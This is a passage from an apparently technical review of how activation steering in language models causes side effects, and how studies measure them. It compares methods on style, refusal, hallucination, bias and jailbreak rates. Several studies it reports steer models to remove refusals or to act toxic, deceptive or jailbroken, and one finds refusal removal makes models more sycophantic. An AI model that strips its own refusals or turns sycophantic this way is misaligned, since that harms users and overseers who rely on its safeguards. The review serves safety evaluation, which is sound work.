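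The forecast does have two advantages over the cosine. It works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector, and it ranks the whole list of side effects better. For new steering vectors, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Repeating the measurement would give 0.83 to 0.91, so there is a lot of room for improvement. The map doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because applying the probes to activations from the steered model gave correlations of only 0.33 to 0.45.

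The forecast's misses are the bigger concern if it is used as a safety check. The top tenth of the list contained only 18% to 23% of the side effects that turned out to be large, so checking only those entries would miss about four in five. Checking the top half would catch 62% to 69%.

The forecasts were also weak on safety. For a set of ten safety behaviours, the rank correlations were 0.11 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 in Qwen2.5-7B. Assuming that each behaviour moves as it does on average under other vectors gave 0.13 and 0.18, though this requires an already measured matrix. The forecast did better on four core safety behaviours, but a ranking of only four items is weak evidence.

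### One judge and one human rater

All of these results depend on ratings from one judge, Gemma-4-31B. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, rated some of the same replies, and the two sets of nearly 35,000 scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. The matrix is therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of Gemma-4-31B, but two language models can misrate a behaviour in the same way.

The comparison with human judgment is much less reassuring. One author rated 20 replies for each of 15 headline behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.70 as the pass mark, and only four behaviours reached it: detecting harmful intent (1.00), empathy (0.99), simplicity for novices (0.87) and using analogies (0.81). The lowest correlation was 0.30. Initiative and giving examples, which dominate the list of strongest side effects, are not among the four.

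With only one rater, there is no way to tell whether the judge or the rater was wrong in the other eleven cases. The rater also corrected a language model's draft ratings instead of rating independently, which may have inflated the agreement. Having several independent raters score the replies behind the largest effects would resolve more of the uncertainty than adding a third judge model.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judge models on 2,377 school essays. When a judge gave several sub-scores at once, its general impression of the essay influenced all of them, which is known as the halo effect. Asking for each sub-score separately halved the effect. Ong and colleagues had the judge rate every behaviour separately, so their ratings already have this protection. The main pattern is also weak in unsteered text, which is further evidence that a halo effect did not create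 it.

The sizes of the effects are less certain than their order. The scores from Sunkavalli's judges all correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. High agreement between two judges on which replies show more initiative is therefore little evidence about whether a reader would notice a change of 0.25 points.

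### Measuring damage in the activations

One way to avoid judges is to measure the disturbance inside the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with a method called COAST. They use "collateral damage" for any unintended change in the activations, harmful or not, and give it a formula. Let h be the activation before steering and x the activation after it, both scaled to length 1. If some other feature of the text corresponds to a direction f, steering changes that feature by fᵀ(x − h), the distance moved along f. Squaring this and averaging over all such features gives

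average of (fᵀ(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. This matrix records how costly it is to move in each direction. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and Σ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A move of 0.2 along the first axis costs 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, and an equally long move along the second costs 0.004.

Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace ffᵀ with hhᵀ, averaged over the activations for 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. This gives a larger penalty to changes along directions that the model uses strongly and often. COAST looks for the x with the lowest penalty that has the required cosine with the steering vector. If every direction had the same penalty, the solution would be to rotate h straight towards the steering vector, a method called Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp result and takes one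 step along the set of equally well-aligned activations to reduce the penalty.

To check that the formula measures something that matters, they steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at various strengths, using COAST and ordinary additive steering, and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On every benchmark, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because stronger steering both moves the activations further and harms the model, so almost any measure of distance would correlate negatively with accuracy.

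Comparing COAST with Slerp is more informative, because Slerp ignores Σ. Averaged over all strengths, accuracy was 65.7% with COAST and 66.0% with Slerp in Llama-3.1-8B, 60.4% and 60.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, 71.4% with both in Qwen2.5-14B, and 72.2% and 71.9% in Gemma-2-9B. COAST steered slightly better in three of the four models. Both methods rotate the activation instead of lengthening it, and with differences this small, the rotation probably explains most of COAST's advantage over additive steering. More optimisation steps might widen the gap between COAST and Slerp.

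Even an accurate single number can't show which behaviour changed. An edit that makes refusals rarer and one that makes jokes rarer can have the same collateral damage. Because the formula squares every change, making refusals stricter also adds as much to the total as making them laxer by the same amount. The web text may give refusal too little weight, since ordinary web pages seldom give a model anything to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues allow users to estimate Σ from other text or to give chosen features more weight. But to protect refusal in this way, a user would have to know which directions it depends on, and the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of steering's effect on refusal.

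## Whether methods that do well on style also do well on safety

Testing a steering method on tone or output language takes fewer resources than testing it on refusals, and the results are easier to interpret. If the methods that did best on style also did best on safety, developers could use style tests to choose a method for safety tasks. Several recent comparisons of methods are relevant to this question, although a method's rank also depends on how the researchers combine efficacy and side effects into a score.

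### Twenty-three methods and a good prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work a given concept into their answers. It uses up to 500 concepts and 15 measures, together called SteerScope. One measure is efficacy, a judge model's rating from 0 to 2 of how clearly the concept appears. Eleven cover side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The other three concern training data and prompts in other languages.

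The composite score averages how much each of the eleven side-effect measures worsens relative to the unsteered model, as a fraction of that measure's range. A composite of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range. Plotting the composite against efficacy at every steering strength gives a curve for each method.

No activation steering method on this plot both expressed the concept more clearly and had smaller side effects than a good prompt written by another language model for each concept. A-PSR, which trains a steering vector together with a rule that varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with side-effect composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Both its effect on the concept score and its composite were larger than the prompt's. Steering also has a strength that an operator can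 adjust, which a prompt lacks.

*AxBench* (2025) had already compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, but it measured only fluency and relevance as side effects. A-PSR does better than the prompt on AxBench's combined score.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether their result depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, this fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

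The wording of the prompt also affects the scores, so a steering method could look good or bad depending on which prompt it is compared with. A second, fixed prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. In Gemma-2-9B, this prompt raised the concept score by 1.45 points, compared with 1.08 for the tailored prompt, but it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.04.

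The composite is a poor guide to safety because gains and losses cancel. Suppose steering makes a model comply more with everything, so that jailbreaks succeed 20 points more often and the model refuses harmless requests 20 points less often. These two changes add up to zero. Averaging also shrinks large changes. If jailbreaks succeeded 55 points more often and nothing else changed, the composite would be 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's composite.

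### Agreement between rankings

Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods separately on each side effect to see what the composite hides. They then computed Spearman correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Agreement was mixed in Gemma-2-2B and generally stronger in Gemma-2-9B. The exception was false refusals, which correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures, so a method's rank on fluency is a poor guide to whether it will make a model refuse harmless requests. One reason may be that a garbled reply is less likely to contain a recognisable refusal.

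Yang and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree better in the larger model because it can solve harder problems, which draw on several abilities at once, so damage to one ability shows up in many scores. The smaller model may do too badly on some tests for any damage to show. The choice of layer could also contribute, since they steered layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller network and 48% of the way through the larger.

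Differences in strength probably account for some of the agreement as well. Each method ran at the strength that gave its best combined score, and some hardly steered at all. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, AUSteer changed the concept, relevance and fluency scores by no more than 0.02 points each. A method that has no effect will rank near the top on every side effect, from fluency to jailbreaks, and one that steers strongly will tend to rank near the bottom. Comparing methods at strengths that produce the same steering effect would show how much agreement remains without these differences.

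Even on language quality alone, the ranking of methods may change when the prompts change. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 points on prompts in English and in four other languages. But fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and by 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance fell by 0.27 and 0.61. With the tailored prompt, fluency fell by less than 0.02 in both cases. Goyal and Daumé would call this a failure of robust specificity.

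### From one safety property to another

If a method's ranking on one safety property doesn't predict its ranking on another, its ranking on style is unlikely to predict safety in general. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less and to show less social bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They steered towards fewer refusals because steering towards more tends to make a model refuse everything.

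They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

If steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.85, the effectiveness is 0.25. Entanglement measures side effects as the root mean square of the changes across all off-target datasets. Like the formula behind COAST, it counts improvements and losses alike.

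The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for the two models with complete results.

| Method | Refusal: Llama | Refusal: Qwen | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.91 | 9.68 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| DIM | 6.70 | 4.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
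| LAT | −0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

ACE and DIM clamp the activation's coordinate along a difference of means. ACE sets it to the average of the negative examples, and DIM sets it to zero. The other three methods add a vector. Clamping is far better at removing refusals, but two of the additive methods do best against hallucination in Llama, and one does best against bias in Qwen. Verdini and colleagues likewise found that the safer rule for synthetic speech depended on the system and the speed.

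When the methods are ranked by this ratio, the rankings for refusal and hallucination correlate at 0.1 in Llama and 0.7 in Qwen. The rankings for refusal and bias correlate at 0.7 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen. All four correlations are positive, but two random rankings of five methods would correlate at 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Siu and colleagues conclude that no ranking is stable across targets. Rankings carried over better between models of the same family. LAT had the best ratio for bias in all three sizes of Qwen they tested.

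The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement can also be higher for weak steering than for strong steering. For example, an effectiveness of 0.07 and an entanglement of 0.01 give a ratio of 7, while 0.50 and 0.10 give 5. LAT's ratio of 8.37 for bias is the second-highest in the table, although every method achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement in bias.

A developer who tests only general abilities such as reasoning can miss the off-target effects of steering. Siu and colleagues found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whatever they steered, but social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgments changed by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other models. Removing refusals consistently made models more sycophantic. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another.

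These figures come from fairly gentle steering. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1, about as much disturbance as Luo and colleagues allowed. Without this limit, entanglement often more than doubled. For refusals, steering only on prompts that resembled the target kept most of the effect and removed much of the entanglement. This worked badly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts.

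### Language, style and safety with the same methods

Unlike the previous two comparisons, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) steers style and safety with the same methods and scores both as targets. It covers nine open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and its targets are nine languages, six styles (formal, informal, funny, serious, and with or without visible reasoning) and eight safety-related behaviours.

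They compared prompting with two ways of using the same difference-of-means vectors. Constant steering adds a fixed multiple at every layer. Contextual steering, which Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced, computes the strength from the current activation:

α = w · h + b  h′ = h + αv

Training sets w and b at each layer and keeps v fixed. The clamp used for speaking rate is a special case, with w = −v and b equal to the target coordinate measured from zero. Training can also produce other rules, such as steering strongly at the start of a reply and very little later. Hsu and colleagues made a model raise the sentiment of one field in a structured reply and lower that of another, which is impossible with a constant steering strength.

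The single-target scores below are from Gurgurov and colleagues, averaged over the nine models and grouped by kind of target. The score is the harmonic mean of success and relevance for languages, styles and truthfulness, and success alone for the other targets.

| Targets | Prompting | Constant steering | Contextual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages | 94.7 | 82.5 | 93.1 |
| Six styles | 82.4 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
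| All eight safety behaviours | 62.6 | 67.1 | 83.1 |
| Truthful, unbiased, non-toxic | 91.0 | 90.1 | 91.9 |
| Refusing | 73.2 | 69.4 | 99.3 |
| Jailbroken, deceptive, biased, toxic | 38.6 | 49.2 | 72.5 |

The methods' ranking on safety is the exact reverse of their ranking on style. A developer who chose a method by its style score would pick prompting, which ranks last on safety.

The last three rows show the source of the reversal. The methods are within two points of one another on the behaviours most people would want, but contextual steering leads on safety because it is much better at making models refuse or misbehave. Prompting fails to make models misbehave partly because they decline when asked to be toxic or to help with harmful requests. The "safety" score therefore measures control over safety-related behaviour in either direction, so a high score can mean that a method is good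 at making models behave harmfully.

The reversal between the two steering methods is also fragile, because it depends on informal writing, where contextual steering scored only 15.4. Without that style, contextual steering would lead constant steering on style by 83.1 to 78.9.

Under constant steering, the models that respond well on style do not clearly respond well on safety overall. The models' average scores on language and style have a rank correlation of 0.8. Safety correlates at −0.2 with style and −0.15 with language, but with nine models neither differs clearly from zero. If we count only truthful, unbiased and non-toxic behaviour, the correlation with style rises to about 0.5. Some of the models that were easiest to steer on style were among the hardest to make toxic or biased. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, constant steering scored 84.0 on style but 0.6 on toxicity.

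The scores for good behaviour are also hard to interpret because the table has no row for the unsteered model. A model that is already polite will score near 100 for non-toxic replies under any method. A model might also score near 100 if steering has ruined its output, because this score ignores relevance.

### Two or three targets at once

Steering several attributes at once changes the ranking of methods again. Gurgurov and colleagues paired every language with every style and safety behaviour, for 126 combinations. The table compares the results for these combinations with the average for the 14 behaviours steered on their own.

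| Method | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| Constant steering | 69.9 | 49.6 |
| Contextual steering, rules trained separately | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Contextual steering, rules trained together | – | 82.5 |

Separately trained contextual steering beats prompting by seven points when there is one target but loses by nearly eight when there are two. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that each rule for setting steering strength was trained on activations that no other vector had altered. Training both rules with both vectors active solves most of this problem. Overlapping directions are not the obvious cause, because the steering vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

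Steering with combined vectors also lowered scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two Llama models averaged 70.7% on four such tests without steering. With two vectors, the average fell to 41.6% under constant steering and 63.9% under jointly trained contextual steering. With three vectors, the averages were 39.2% and 61.2%, respectively.

The three-vector test covers 108 combinations of a language, a style and a safety behaviour. Joint training scored at least 80% in every model, but a model can score that high and still do poorly on safety. For example, a model that scores 95% on language, 95% on relevance, 90% on style and 60% on safety has a harmonic mean of 82%.

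Because safety was one of the steering targets, these combined scores don't show whether steering language or style alone affects safety. Testing that would require giving harmful requests to a model steered towards, say, formal Polish, without a refusal vector.

### The same results under different scoring rules

Some reversals between rankings come from how the scores are calculated. The following results from Yang and colleagues are for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, and LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. The concept, relevance and fluency scores each range from 0 to 2.

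| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in harmonic mean | Gain minus both losses | Gain minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 | **0.832** | 0.895 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | **0.947** | 0.760 | **1.036** |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 0.877 | 0.749 | 0.978 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.798 | 0.746 | 0.912 |

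On the same model replies, the prompt ranks third by the harmonic mean, first when we subtract both losses, and last when we subtract their average.

*AxBench* uses the harmonic mean, which favours methods that nearly always insert the concept, such as A-PSR, because a reply without the concept scores zero. Subtracting both losses gives a point of relevance the same weight as a point of efficacy, so the full loss in relevance lowers A-PSR's score. Averaging the losses halves that penalty, and adding more measures that steering doesn't affect to the average would reduce it further.

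Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, use a rule of the last kind, called the net steering effect. They steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise one of four values when answering questions about climate policy, such as factual accuracy or social justice. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the intended value, the spillover is how often it won on average on the other three, and

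net steering effect = target effect − spillover

They also corrected for overlap between the steering vectors by scaling each one so that their sum moves the activation along the target direction but not the others.

| Vectors | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Difference of means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
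| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

By target effect alone, the corrected principal component is best. By net effect, the corrected difference of means wins easily.

That win depends on what counts as a side effect. As in the comparisons by Cho and colleagues, a spillover of 50% means no change. The uncorrected difference of means had a spillover of 49.4%, so it had almost no average effect on the other values. After the correction, the steered answers won only 42.9% of the time, so they emphasized those values less than the unsteered answers did. This 6.5-point drop accounts for about half of the 14 points. It may suit someone who wants one value to stand out, but by the definition of specificity it is a larger side effect than before. It would be better to measure how far each value's win rate is from 50% in either direction.

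A full curve avoids having to decide how much efficacy is worth a given amount of side effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that turning A-PSR down until it matched the prompt's concept gain of 0.957 left it with a relevance loss of 0.20. The prompt would then be the better choice at that gain, because its relevance loss is only 0.111, but only A-PSR could reach a gain of 1.3. A single score for each method would not show both of these facts.

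Someone plotting a curve still has to choose what to put on the other axis, and using the composite brings back the cancelling and dilution described earlier. Yang and colleagues therefore also plot each of the eleven side effects separately. A developer who can accept slightly less relevant answers but no increase in successful jailbreaks can first rule out the settings that exceed a limit on the jailbreak curve, then compare efficacy among the rest.
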